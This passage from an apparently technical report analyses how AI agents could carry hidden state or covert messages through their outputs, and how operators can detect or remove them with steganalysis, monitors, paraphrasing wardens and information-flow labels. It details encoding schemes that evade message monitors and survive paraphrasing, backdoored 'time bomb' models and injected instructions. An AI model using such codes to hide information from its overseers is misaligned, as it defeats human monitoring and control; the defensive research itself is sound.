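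The filter has to cover indirect records too. A list of eight files sorted by when they last changed can appear in 40,320 orders, so the order can carry about 15.3 bits even if the list shows no dates. Sorting the files by name removes the effect of timing on the order, although a model that chooses the names could still hide information in them.

Rounding run times keeps them partly useful but leaves a smaller channel. If a run can last up to a minute, rounding down to a multiple of ten seconds leaves six values, or 2.6 bits. If it can last an hour, the same rounding leaves 360 values, or 8.5 bits, so limiting the running time matters as much as rounding. A sender can also avoid errors from small variations in speed by aiming for the middle of each ten-second band. Even a record that shows only whether a run was short or long carries one bit, which is enough for a trigger with two conditions.

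Some agents need times. An agent trying to speed up a slow program has to know how long the program takes, but it can usually measure that again in the current session instead of reading an old log. A calendar assistant needs the dates of meetings, but seldom the second at which an earlier session saved them. Removing unneeded times should therefore do little harm in most systems. But it blocks only a small part of what one run can pass to the next, because the text of an ordinary reply can hide hundreds of bits, and a sender who can use the text has little reason to use timing.

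## Can hidden state in outputs be detected?

The US security criteria of the 1980s required developers of the more trusted systems to search for covert channels before anyone used them. Gligor describes a channel in this search as a variable inside the trusted part of the system, an operation that lets one process change it, and another that lets a second process see the change. The search should list every such variable and its operations.

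### Searching the design

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from 1983, is a table for finding possible covert channels. For each operation and shared variable, the analyst writes R if the operation reads the variable and M if it modifies it, then adds the indirect reads. If one operation reads x, and another modifies x after reading y, the first operation indirectly reads y. A variable is suspicious if one process can modify it and another, which should receive nothing from the first, can read it. The analyst then looks for a way to use the variable as a channel in practice.

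The same method works for AI agents. Suppose a software company runs coding sessions, which read and update a notes file and a code repository. Its support sessions answer tickets and consult the repository. Once a week, a script copies a digest of the tickets into the notes file. With indirect reads in brackets, the matrix is:

| Job | Notes file | Repository | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session | R, M | R, M | (R) |
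| Support session | (R) | R | R, M |
| Weekly digest | (R), M | (R) | R |

Coding sessions never open tickets, but they read notes that the script took from tickets. Support sessions then read code written by sessions that opened the notes file, even though they never open it themselves. Every job therefore reads every store, directly or indirectly, so something a support session wrote can pass through the notes and the code and return to support. The matrix also shows that removing the weekly digest would stop ticket text from reaching coding sessions.

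Kemmerer's method lets the analyst dismiss a channel if the flow is authorised or if the sender and receiver are the same process. An analyst who applied those rules carelessly would dismiss most of the channels in this table. The company set up the notes file on purpose, so that flow looks authorised, and a coding session that writes to a later one looks like a single process sending data to itself. To find reingestion, the analyst has to count each session as a separate process.

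The matrix identifies the routes information can take but does not show how it is encoded. For example, an analyst can see from it that a coding session reads the repository, but not whether the order of the functions carries a bit. An operating system has a limited number of shared variables, such as the count of free disk blocks. But in a text, the variable could be the number of examples, a choice between synonyms, or any combination of such features, so an analyst could never give every feature its own column.

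Even finding the routes requires a complete description of the system. Gligor compares a matrix built from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

Source-code analysis follows information through each statement of a program. The statement "a := b" moves information from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from v to w, because the value of w can reveal whether v equals k. A tool then tries to prove that the security policy allows each flow. On SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, 68 flows failed this check, but only 14 caused covert channels. In a program of about twenty lines, another tool reported 117 illegal flows, of which 116 were false. Analysts spent two programmer-years applying a more discriminating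 method to Secure Xenix by hand.

Flow analysis of a language model would show that every input token can influence every output token, which is true but doesn't help anyone find a hidden message.

Noninterference analysis checks whether one user's outputs would stay the same if the system had never received another user's inputs. The unwinding theorem lets analysts check this one step at a time instead of examining every possible history. Gligor recommends the method for processes that are meant to be isolated, rather than for components with many shared variables. A system that reuses its outputs fails the check, because a report written on Monday is supposed to affect a summary of it written on Thursday. The analysis doesn't distinguish that intended effect from the effect of a mark hidden in the report.

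### Inspecting the text

Steganalysis, the search for hidden messages, tries to decide whether a text came from the ordinary distribution P_c or from the distribution of texts with messages, P_s. A detector can raise a false alarm on an ordinary text, with probability α, or miss a hidden message, with probability β. Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated this as a hypothesis test and showed that the divergence between the two distributions limits how well any detector can do:

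α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D(P_c‖P_s).

The left side is the divergence between the detector's answers on the two kinds of text. The detector computes its answer from the text, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart.

Suppose the divergence is 0.01 bits per reply. A detector that never raises a false alarm can catch at most 0.7% of the hidden messages, and one that raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary replies can catch at most 8%. Over 100 independent replies, the divergence adds up to 1 bit, and the 8% limit rises to about 60%. A slightly imperfect scheme therefore becomes easier to detect with use. If the divergence is exactly zero, more replies don't help the detector.

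Cachin's limit holds even for detectors with unlimited computing power. The weaker condition of Hopper, Langford and von Ahn covers only efficient detectors, and requires that their advantage over guessing become negligible as the secret key gets longer. For this condition, *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) assumes that the sender and receiver share the key and that there is a way to draw samples from the ordinary distribution.

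*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* points out that a sender can hide data without a key if the data already looks like random noise. Schroeder de Witt adds that with enough entropy in the text, capable agents can hide a channel from any efficient passive monitor without sharing a secret key.

A deployed model's replies usually have enough entropy to hide state. An attacker can supply a key through fine-tuning or the system prompt, which makes it available in every later session. Without an attacker, the model would have to develop a key or a keyless method itself. The state in Salem and colleagues' time bomb starts as eight 0s, which don't look like noise, so the time bomb would need a key or a keyless method to be undetectable.

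Control over sampling is harder to get. The provably secure schemes have to select each token themselves, but in an ordinary service the software around the model does that. A model could force a token by raising its probability, but a defender who ran the same prompt many times might notice that the replies varied too little. An attacker who has compromised the agent's software controls the sampling, and an agent that can run code might be able to run its own sampler.

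The undetectability results are therefore most worrying when the attacker controls the software as well as the model. Cruder codes, such as the time bomb's invisible characters, are easier to find.

For subtler codes, defenders may not know what ordinary text looks like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that, for the reasoning models write before they answer, a defender can't collect a clean reference sample without already knowing which texts contain hidden messages. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign either, because it can be a harmless effect of training, and a well-hidden message looks normal.

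### What a monitor of messages misses

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender who knows the ordinary distribution exactly can still miss a leak. In the paper's task, an agent reads a computer incident record and sends a short message that assigns the incident to one of 16 routes. The record also contains administrative details that the receiver doesn't need, including one private bit.

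Suppose each message consists of the correct route and one extra bit. An honest agent sets the extra bit by flipping a coin, while a leaking agent copies the private bit, which is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both agents route every incident correctly and send the same messages equally often, so a monitor that can't see the private bit can't tell them apart, however many separate incidents it observes.

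Pandey and colleagues then tested a leak with a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A program drew up to 16 ordinary replies and sent the first one whose hash, a short number computed from the text, ended in the private bit. If none matched, it drew one more and sent it regardless. If each reply has an even chance of matching, this method sends the wrong bit in an average of one in 131,072 (2¹⁷) messages. The hash gave the correct bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The leaking agent's routing accuracy was 98.6%, against 98.9% for the honest agent.

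A monitor's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random leaking message above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that examined the messages' structure, characters or predictability of wording scored between 0.49 and 0.50. A monitor that knew the selection rule and the honest model's probabilities scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. At its working threshold, it caught 56% of the leaking groups and flagged one of the 64 honest groups.

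That success depended partly on a fault in the honest model. Its instructions prohibited disclosing the administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages stated at least one. Selecting replies that matched the private bit changed how often such messages appeared, which the monitor detected. When Pandey and colleagues used a sender that corrected for this change, the monitor's score on groups of 16 fell to 0.540, while the hash still gave the right bit in 97.7% of rounds.

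A monitor that knew both the code and the private bits scored 1.000 on groups of 16 against both senders. An operator who stores each output with the input that produced it could therefore check whether some feature of the outputs correlates with a fact in the inputs. But the operator would have to guess the feature and the fact, and a sender who shares a fresh key bit with the receiver for each message can defeat this check. Detection is easier when the same hidden bit appears in reply after reply, as the time bomb's state does, because a monitor that knows the code will notice the repetition within a few rounds.

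These results come from one small model and 64 invented records, and an outside program did the selecting. They show what a compromised agent can get past a monitor, but not what a model does unaided.

### Replacing the text

An operator can also look for the effects of hidden state without knowing how it is encoded. In a substitution test, the operator takes a stored output that a later session would normally read and gets an equivalent text from another source. The operator then runs the later session many times with each text, keeping everything else the same. If the session's behaviour differs by more than the change of wording can explain, the original probably carried hidden state.

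The test needs several controls:

- The substitute should come from a person or an unrelated model. If the original model rewrites the text, it may read the hidden state and write it again.
- A reviewer who doesn't know which text is the original should check that both contain the same facts. A missing fact could change the behaviour by itself.
- Comparing two independent substitutes with each other shows how much ordinary differences in wording matter.
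- Planting a known hidden state in some outputs shows whether the test would catch one.

Anthropic has used a related test to look for encoded reasoning in its models. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, another model paraphrases the reasoning, and Anthropic fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the original text and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the paraphrase may have removed something useful hidden in the original wording, or it may have dropped a legitimate step. Finding no difference doesn't rule out a code, because some codes survive paraphrasing and the base model may fail to learn the code from the examples. A substitution test on returning outputs avoids the training step, since the suspected model reads both texts itself, but it still depends on a good substitute.

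Rare triggers require many runs. If the hidden state changes the behaviour in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one change in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that chance 95%, the operator needs

n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs takes about 300 runs to find, and one that appears in 0.1% takes about 3,000. Suppose one stored document in 100 carries a time bomb with seven of its eight conditions met, and one test question in 50 mentions the missing condition. A random pairing sets off the bomb once in 5,000 runs, so finding it takes about 15,000 runs. An operator who knew the missing condition could put it in every question and would need only about 300.

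These figures assume that the behaviour never occurs without the hidden state, as with urging someone to buy a fictional cryptocurrency. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of later sessions anyway, and the hidden state raises this to 6%, the operator needs roughly 8,200 runs with each text for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Schroeder de Witt warns that agents may learn to authenticate their messages, in which case an overseer who pretends to be a collaborator would get no response. A substitution test is less vulnerable to this because it replays a genuine output, including whatever authenticates it. It can still fail if the model recognises the test.

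### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues measure hidden information by how much it helps different readers. The Receiver is the model that may know the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task, first without the suspicious text and then with it. If reading the text improves the Receiver's performance by I_rec and the Sentinel's by I_sen, the steganographic gap is

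Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by I_rec gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is the share of the text's usefulness that only the Receiver gets.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track coin flips in code, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading the coded reasoning raised the trained model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of a Sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. With a Sentinel that had learned none of the code words, the gap was 0.92. In a test with a simpler two-word code, Sentinels that reasoned for longer worked out the code more often, and the gap shrank.

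The measure doesn't need a reference sample of clean text, and it can in principle detect a hidden message that leaves no statistical trace. It depends on how useful the hidden information is rather than how many bits it takes up, so it suits triggers and yes-or-no secrets.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, so an auditor who chooses the wrong one will miss the hidden message. Anwar and colleagues disguised some reasoning with a cipher that changes letters but not digits. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the original problem, because the numbers were still readable. It was large when the task was to spot remarks about being under evaluation, which the researchers had planted.

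A zero gap doesn't rule out carried state either. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, then to predict the decision from the summary. An untrained Sentinel predicted the decision just as accurately, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap. By this definition the tone isn't steganographic, because any capable model can read it. That includes a later session, so state carried in a document's tone would influence that session without producing a gap.

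Anwar and colleagues consider delay the main weakness of their approach, because it can only detect hidden information that affects behaviour during the test. A time bomb with two conditions still unmet does nothing unusual. An auditor who suspected its purpose could ask both the Receiver and the Sentinel whether the company had ever failed to pay wages, and see whether the Receiver answered better. The Receiver could also perform badly on purpose, but it would have to estimate how well an unknown Sentinel would do.

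### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested whether reingestion can expose backdoors. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and used each reply as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They tested six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to produce a malicious response to certain requests. With twenty starting prompts per model, the test exposed the backdoor in 23 of 120 chains (19.2%), covering five of the six models. It also flagged two of 120 chains from clean models, so 23 of its 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%.

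The test finds backdoors because the model drifts into writing its own trigger in readable text, not because its outputs carry hidden state. Placing a reply where the user's prompt belongs led the model to write more text like the user prompts in its training data, and 80% of those prompts were triggers. One chain that began with a question about coffee arrived at "i need the api key for the stripe account".

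Realistic attacks poison about 1 to 3% of the training data, and Hasan and Hossain didn't test whether the method works at that level. The method would probably miss a time bomb like the one Salem and colleagues built, because chains that start with jokes and coffee are unlikely to meet its eight conditions about a company's finances.

### False alarms when hidden state is rare

Hasan and Hossain's test has a precision of 92.0% when half the chains come from backdoored models. If only one in 100 did, the test would catch about 19 of the 100 such chains in a sample of 10,000. It would also flag about 165 of the 9,900 clean chains, so only about one in ten flagged chains would come from a backdoored model.

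The table gives the share of alarms that would be correct for this test, for Pandey and colleagues' best realistic monitor, and for an imaginary detector that catches 99% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Detector | Half of cases are real (%) | 1 in 100 is real (%) | 1 in 1,000 is real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding test | 92.0 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Selection-aware monitor, 16 messages | 97.3 | 26.7 | 3.5 |
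| Imaginary detector | 99.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 |

The first two rows are rough, because they rest on two false alarms in 120 chains and one in 64 groups.

If a company had a million stored outputs and 100 of them carried hidden state, the imaginary detector would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

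Checking each flagged output with a different test would help. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Anwar and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a statistical test that needs little computation screens the text and their own behavioural test examines the suspicious cases. But a message that matches the ordinary distribution will usually pass the statistical screen, and the behavioural test that might have caught it will then not be run.

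## Does cleaning or rewriting outputs close the channel?

An operator who alters every text doesn't have to work out which ones carry hidden state. The idea comes from the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a secret message. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden changes them to destroy any hidden message.

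Wartime and postal censors altered messages to block hidden signals long before computers. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) mentions censors who deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply asked "is father dead or deceased?" The change removed whatever the choice of word was meant to convey, but the telegram still reported a death.

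An active warden can block the channel if he understands the letters as well as the prisoners do and can cleanly separate each letter's content from the arbitrary choices in how it is expressed. He can then replace those choices with his own. Otherwise he can only add noise. Suppose Alice hides each bit in a secret set of k bits, using an even number of 1s for a 0 and an odd number for a 1. If the warden can change only one bit in k without ruining the letters, Anderson and Petitcolas calculate that about 37% of the sets will be unchanged. Roughly 43% of the hidden bits then arrive wrong, which leaves a capacity of about 0.013 bits per set. Sending eight bits would take at least 600 sets, so the noise greatly reduces the channel's capacity but doesn't close it.

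A hidden message is easier to disrupt when the sender has no secret key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, show that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a message grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. In a text 100 times as long, about ten times as many errors are enough, so the warden needs to alter a much smaller share of it. This limit would matter most if a model began carrying state without an attacker to supply a key.

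### Four levels of cleaning

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory applied the idea to computer networks by routing all traffic through active wardens. These alter the traffic as far as users will accept, while destroying anything hidden in it. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* concentrates on network protocols, which define exactly what each field means. Ordinary prose has no such definition, so an operator has to decide how much of it later readers need. There are four main levels, from the least discarded to the most:

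- Normalising characters removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with standard ones. The visible text stays the same.
- Fixing formats and field order standardises spacing and layout, and sorts anything whose order has no meaning, such as the named fields of a record.
- Paraphrasing with another model replaces the words and sentence structure but keeps the content.
- Reducing the text to a fixed set of fields keeps, for example, a category and a yes-or-no answer, and discards everything else.

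### Invisible marks and meaning-level codes

In February 2026, Salem and colleagues tested character cleaning and paraphrasing on the invisible characters that their time bomb used. Each method removed the hidden state completely.

The researchers also tested a code of theirs that puts eight bits into the content of a reply. Character cleaning made no difference, because the code uses no special characters. Of the 100 replies for which they told GPT-5.2 what to encode, 98 were correct before paraphrasing and 95 afterwards, a fall from about 7.7 to 7.3 bits per reply. The sample is too small to measure the loss precisely, and GPT-5.2 both wrote and judged the replies, but most of the encoded information clearly survived paraphrasing.

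GPT-5.2 succeeded 18% of the time when it had to work out the bits itself, and paraphrasing would probably lower that only to about 17%. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the model's difficulty in writing the code. Salem and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which codes that are easy to write are also easy to remove. Paraphrasing is still useful because it forces an attacker to use a code that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong.

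That advantage probably won't last. The 18% comes from one prompted model that is no longer current, and Salem and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning a model on this code. Reasoning and fine-tuning both made models much better at carrying state in invisible characters, and there is no obvious reason a meaning-level code couldn't improve the same way.

Later results suggest that rewriting outputs narrows the channel without closing it. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that open models given bits to hide could reliably encode them in the meaning of a text, and that much of this code survived ordinary paraphrasing. A paraphraser told which feature to flatten cut the share of messages recovered by 58 to 72 percentage points. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that rewriting the messages between frontier agents cut recovery from 98.8% to 45%. However, the agents partly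 adapted when rewriting began with their first exchange, and some rewrites changed facts.

### Rewriting only what looks suspicious

An operator might try to save money by rewriting only the texts that a detector flags. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) compared this with rewriting everything. They took 104 ordinary replies and made versions of each that hid a message in the choice of tokens, the choice of synonyms or invisible characters. A small model with about 2 billion parameters rewrote the texts. They used two detectors, a sensitive one tuned to balance missed messages against false alarms and a cautious one set to flag about 1% of clean replies.

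| Out of 104 replies | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages blocked | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages blocked | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Clean replies altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter blocked almost every synonym message it received, but the cautious detector sent it only one, so a better rewriter would not have helped. A separate scanner caught all the invisible characters, whichever detector was in use.

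Because detection is uneven, an attacker can also switch to whichever code gets through. In a four-round test on 48 replies, attackers who switched codes after a failure delivered 19 hidden bits in the last round, compared with 10 for those who never switched. The extra bits came from only six replies, and the gain was not statistically significant after Dimgba and Williams corrected for multiple comparisons.

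*Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) proposes a warden who keeps changing the rules to counter senders who adapt to fixed filters. Dimgba and Williams tried a version of this by adding randomness to the rewriting, but found no clear benefit. This approach also can't affect text that never reaches the rewriter.

### A checkpoint for outgoing messages

In May 2026, Metere proposed a reference monitor that combines several kinds of cleaning. A reference monitor is a small trusted component through which every relevant message must pass. Outgoing text goes through a fixed sequence of stages. Each stage can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel the message, and no later stage can reverse a cancellation.

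The monitor first normalises characters and sorts fields, so the later stages receive standard text. It then blocks passwords and other credentials, measures random-looking data, and flags messages that repeat earlier ones with cosmetic changes. Next, it standardises spacing, punctuation and word choice, and finally it controls timing and volume. If an enforcing stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message. An optional stage rephrases the message with a language model, but if the model is unavailable, the message goes out unchanged.

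The monitor also gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a fixed rate, a method known as a leaky bucket. For each message, it subtracts a high estimate of how much data the message could hide. A block of random-looking letters and digits counts for up to six bits per character. If the operator allowed 1,000 bits an hour, a block of 500 characters would use 3,000 bits, and the monitor would delay or cancel the message.

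The ledger implements a capacity limit, but it can count only what the scanner measures. A reply that hides eight bits in its meaning looks like ordinary prose, so the ledger would probably count few or none of those bits.

To test the monitor, Metere wrote fifteen encoders that hide random bits in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, with a decoder for each. The residual capacity is the mutual information I(X;Y) between the hidden bits X and the decoded bits Y. In a small sample, this estimate tends to come out above zero even when X and Y are unrelated, so Metere subtracts the Miller-Madow correction,

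(r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2),

where r and c are the numbers of values that X and Y take, and N is the number of samples. For 1,000 ordinary bits, the correction is about 0.0007 bits.

When every stage enforced its changes, fourteen of the fifteen encoders had a residual capacity of zero. The exception hides data in the overall brightness of images, and the monitor limits it to 3 bits per image by default. In the default configuration, the monitor enforces only the changes that Metere considers harmless and logs what the other stages would have done. The average reduction in capacity for the text and timing encoders was only 60.2% in that configuration. The monitor flagged every message hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or random-looking blocks, but let them all through intact.

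The zeros show that Metere's decoders failed, but they don't show that the channels were closed. The delivered text contains at least as much information about the hidden bits as any one decoder's output, so a better decoder might recover something. None of the encoders hides data in the meaning of a text. The benchmark also leaves out the model-based rephrasing stage, because that stage needs a live model and its output varies. The text results come from 20 trials per encoder and don't measure how much full enforcement damages ordinary messages.

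Metere works for Enclawed, the company whose software includes the monitor, so has a commercial interest in the results. Other people can add encoders to the benchmark, and a test by someone trying to beat the monitor would be more informative than the existing scores.

The text stages act on the messages an agent sends. Notes and code that the agent saves to a shared store can also return as inputs, so they would need their own checkpoints.

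### Why useful meaning leaves a channel

Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, calls a channel supraliminal if an active warden can see the information in it but can't change it. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story that encodes a message in the places it mentions and their order. To change the places, the warden might have to rewrite the whole plot.

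The same argument sets a floor for paraphrasing. Let S be the hidden state, M the meaning that the rewriter has to preserve, and T′ the rewritten text. Suppose the rewriter chooses all the wording afresh, so that the original can influence T′ only through M. If a reader can recover M from T′, then

I(S;T′) = I(S;M) ≤ H(M).

The rewriter has removed all the information hidden in the wording, but the information hidden in the choice of meaning remains. To remove more, it would have to change the meaning or leave the original model less choice about what to say.

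That choice can carry enough information to matter. Suppose a user asks for the three main risks to a business, and ten are equally reasonable. The reply can select three in 120 ways, which can encode 6.9 bits. If it also ranks them, there are 720 possibilities and 9.5 bits, more than the time bomb's entire state. Sorting the risks alphabetically would remove 2.6 of those bits, but the user would lose the ranking.

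Meaning also includes nuance, uncertainty and tone. Anwar and colleagues told a paraphraser meant to destroy hidden messages to choose its own vocabulary, sentence boundaries and paragraph breaks, but to keep every claim, nuance and hedge. For example, it must preserve the uncertainty in "roughly 37%". They also told it to preserve tone, although in their own loan experiment the tone of a summary was enough to predict the decision.

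Rewriting a reply preserves its meaning, which can hide much less data than its wording can. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) identifies low capacity as the main drawback of methods that hide data by rephrasing whole sentences, and *Supraliminal Audio Steganography* (2009) says that channels based on meaning often have a very low rate. Thorough rewriting might therefore reduce a reply's hidden capacity from hundreds of bits to around ten. That would help protect long secrets, but it would still leave enough capacity to leak the answer to a yes-or-no question.

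When an output has a fixed set of fields, it is easy to count how much it can hide. A record with eight possible categories, four priorities and a yes-or-no answer has 64 possible values, so it can hide at most 6 bits. The time bomb's whole state fits in two such records but not in one. A value that the input fully determines, such as the total of a column of figures, can't hide anything, because the operator can check it and any other value is an error.

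### What cleaning costs

Character cleaning takes almost no computing power and rarely harms English text. It is more likely to harm text in Persian and several Indian languages, where some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. Dimgba and Williams recommend testing cleaning rules on multilingual text before using them.

Paraphrasing is riskier because it can change a reply's meaning. In Dimgba and Williams's four-round test, the rewriter altered 16 of the 48 clean replies. The altered replies averaged about 0.96 in similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, but the same model rewrote and scored them. A high score also doesn't show that the rewriter kept every fact. Changing "may" to "must" barely alters a sentence's general meaning but could matter a great deal in a contract.

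Code is easier to clean than prose in one respect, because an operator can run tests to check that it still works. A formatter can standardise the layout, and other tools can replace code with equivalent code. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that a software pirate who knows every equivalence an author used to hide marks may be able to erase them completely. Comments and variable names still need the same treatment as prose, and the choice of algorithm is part of the meaning.

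Paraphrasing every output also means generating each text twice and making users wait for the second version. A small rewriter reduces this overhead, and the one Dimgba and Williams tested was good enough for the codes they tried. Salem and colleagues still expect the overhead to be a serious obstacle because models produce so much text and it can return to them by so many routes.

### Cleaning at output or at input

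Cleaning text as it leaves a model is the only option that helps with secrecy, because an outsider can read a message as soon as it arrives. It also handles each text just once. But it misses text the model wrote before the operator installed the cleaner and text from models that other people run. Under the OR rule, a single untreated document from either source can restore bits that the cleaner removed everywhere else.

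Cleaning text as it enters a session catches those old copies, including ones that left the company and came back by email. The operator doesn't have to know which documents a model wrote, but has to clean human writing too. This method protects only the operator's own sessions, and it does nothing about a secret that an outsider has already read.

Cleaning inputs can also involve much more text than cleaning outputs. A session that loads twenty 500-token passages to write a 400-token reply takes in 10,000 tokens, so paraphrasing the input means rewriting 25 times as much text as paraphrasing the output. Saving the cleaned passages would avoid repeating the work. Some tasks rule out paraphrasing the input, because a model can't proofread a contract or fix a program if it receives only a reworded version.

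Even a small failure rate adds up when a session reads many documents. If one in 104 messages hidden in synonym choices survives rewriting, and a session loads twenty documents that each carry one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18%. If the messages are instead encoded in the text's meaning and survive paraphrasing 95% of the time, at least one is practically certain to get through.

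Operators can feasibly normalise characters and sort fields at both ends of the channel. They could reserve paraphrasing for text that passes from one user or project to another, where hidden state would do the most harm, but only if they track where each piece of text came from.

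## What do information-flow labels guarantee for a language model?

An operator who knows where each text came from can use information-flow control, which attaches a label to every piece of data, carries the labels through each computation, and blocks any flow that the labels forbid. The check compares labels without examining the text, so its result doesn't depend on how well a sender has hidden a message there.

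### Labels and joins

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, in which a ⊑ b means that data with label a may flow to a place with label b. Any two labels have a join, a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. If a program computes z from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

With only two labels, public and secret, anything computed from secret data is labeled secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer scheme in which each label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cleo may read a text based on both.

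The Bell-LaPadula model, from the same decade, turns the order into two rules: a program may not read data above its own level or write to a level below it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity. In his ordering, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A label can also cover both secrecy and integrity. For example, a summary of a secret, trusted contract and a public, untrusted web page is secret and untrusted.

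### Explicit flows, implicit flows and noninterference

Copying a bank balance into an email is an explicit flow, while sending a blank email only when the balance is high is an implicit flow. A system can catch implicit flows by also labeling the program's current position, so that once the program has branched on a secret, everything it does inside that branch counts as secret.

Even this can fail, as J. S. Fenton showed in a 1974 paper on memoryless subsystems. Suppose two public variables both start as true. If the balance is high, the program sets the first to false. If the first is still true, the program sets the second to false. The second variable therefore ends up true exactly when the balance is high. When the balance is high, though, the program never assigns a value to the second variable, so a monitor that updates labels only when an assignment runs leaves it public.

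Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's definition of noninterference, from 1982, covers both kinds of flow. Write x ∼ₙ x′ if two inputs agree on everything that an observer at level n may see. A program f is noninterfering if, for every level n,

x ∼ₙ x′ implies f(x) ∼ₙ f(x′).

Bell-LaPadula does not guarantee noninterference, as Millen's disk quota example showed. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* points out that Bell-LaPadula is stricter in another respect. It forbids a low-level user from having one secret file copied into another, which noninterference allows because no information flows back to that user.

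### One label for the whole context

Because every input token can influence every output token in a language model, the safe rule gives the output the join of all the input labels:

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₖ).

A language model's inputs include the system prompt, the user's messages, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default for AI agents.

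Suppose a model reads a public price list and a board-only merger plan in one session, then drafts a letter to a supplier. It hides eight bits about the merger in the letter, using invisible characters, synonyms, or the choice of which products to mention. Whichever it uses, the letter is labelled "board only" because the merger plan was in the context, so the monitor blocks it. A detector would have to recognise the code, and a paraphraser would not remove information hidden in the choice of products.

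The argument applies beyond this example. A text may go to an observer at level n only if the join of its input labels is ⊑ n, which requires every input label to be ⊑ n. The model therefore wrote the text entirely from material the observer was allowed to see, so the text can't carry hidden information about any other material.

Encryption doesn't help the sender either. In one of Purdue University's examples, a system combines a secret message with a random string and shows the result to a low-level user. The result looks random and she learns nothing from it without the string, but a later session that had the string could use it as a key to recover the whole message. The whole-context rule would still label the result secret.

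The rule would also block an honest letter to the supplier, and it controls only flows between different labels. The eight signs of financial trouble in Salem and colleagues' time bomb could all come from a company's own accounts, in sessions run by the same manager. Every input would be trusted and she could read all of it, so the hidden state could pass from one session to the next without breaking any rule. Giving each session its own label would stop this, but she would need special permission to reuse any of her own reports. Labels are much better at keeping one person's secrets from another than at isolating one person's sessions from each other.

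### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The whole-context rule is very restrictive for a simple agent, because once the agent has read one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. Two systems published in 2025 reduce this problem by keeping the planning model from reading text it doesn't need.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the first, CaMeL, with Google DeepMind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged model that receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values such as an email address, but it can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. Malicious instructions in a message can make the quarantined model return the wrong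 address, but they can't add a step to the plan. The policy can then block anything from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted source.

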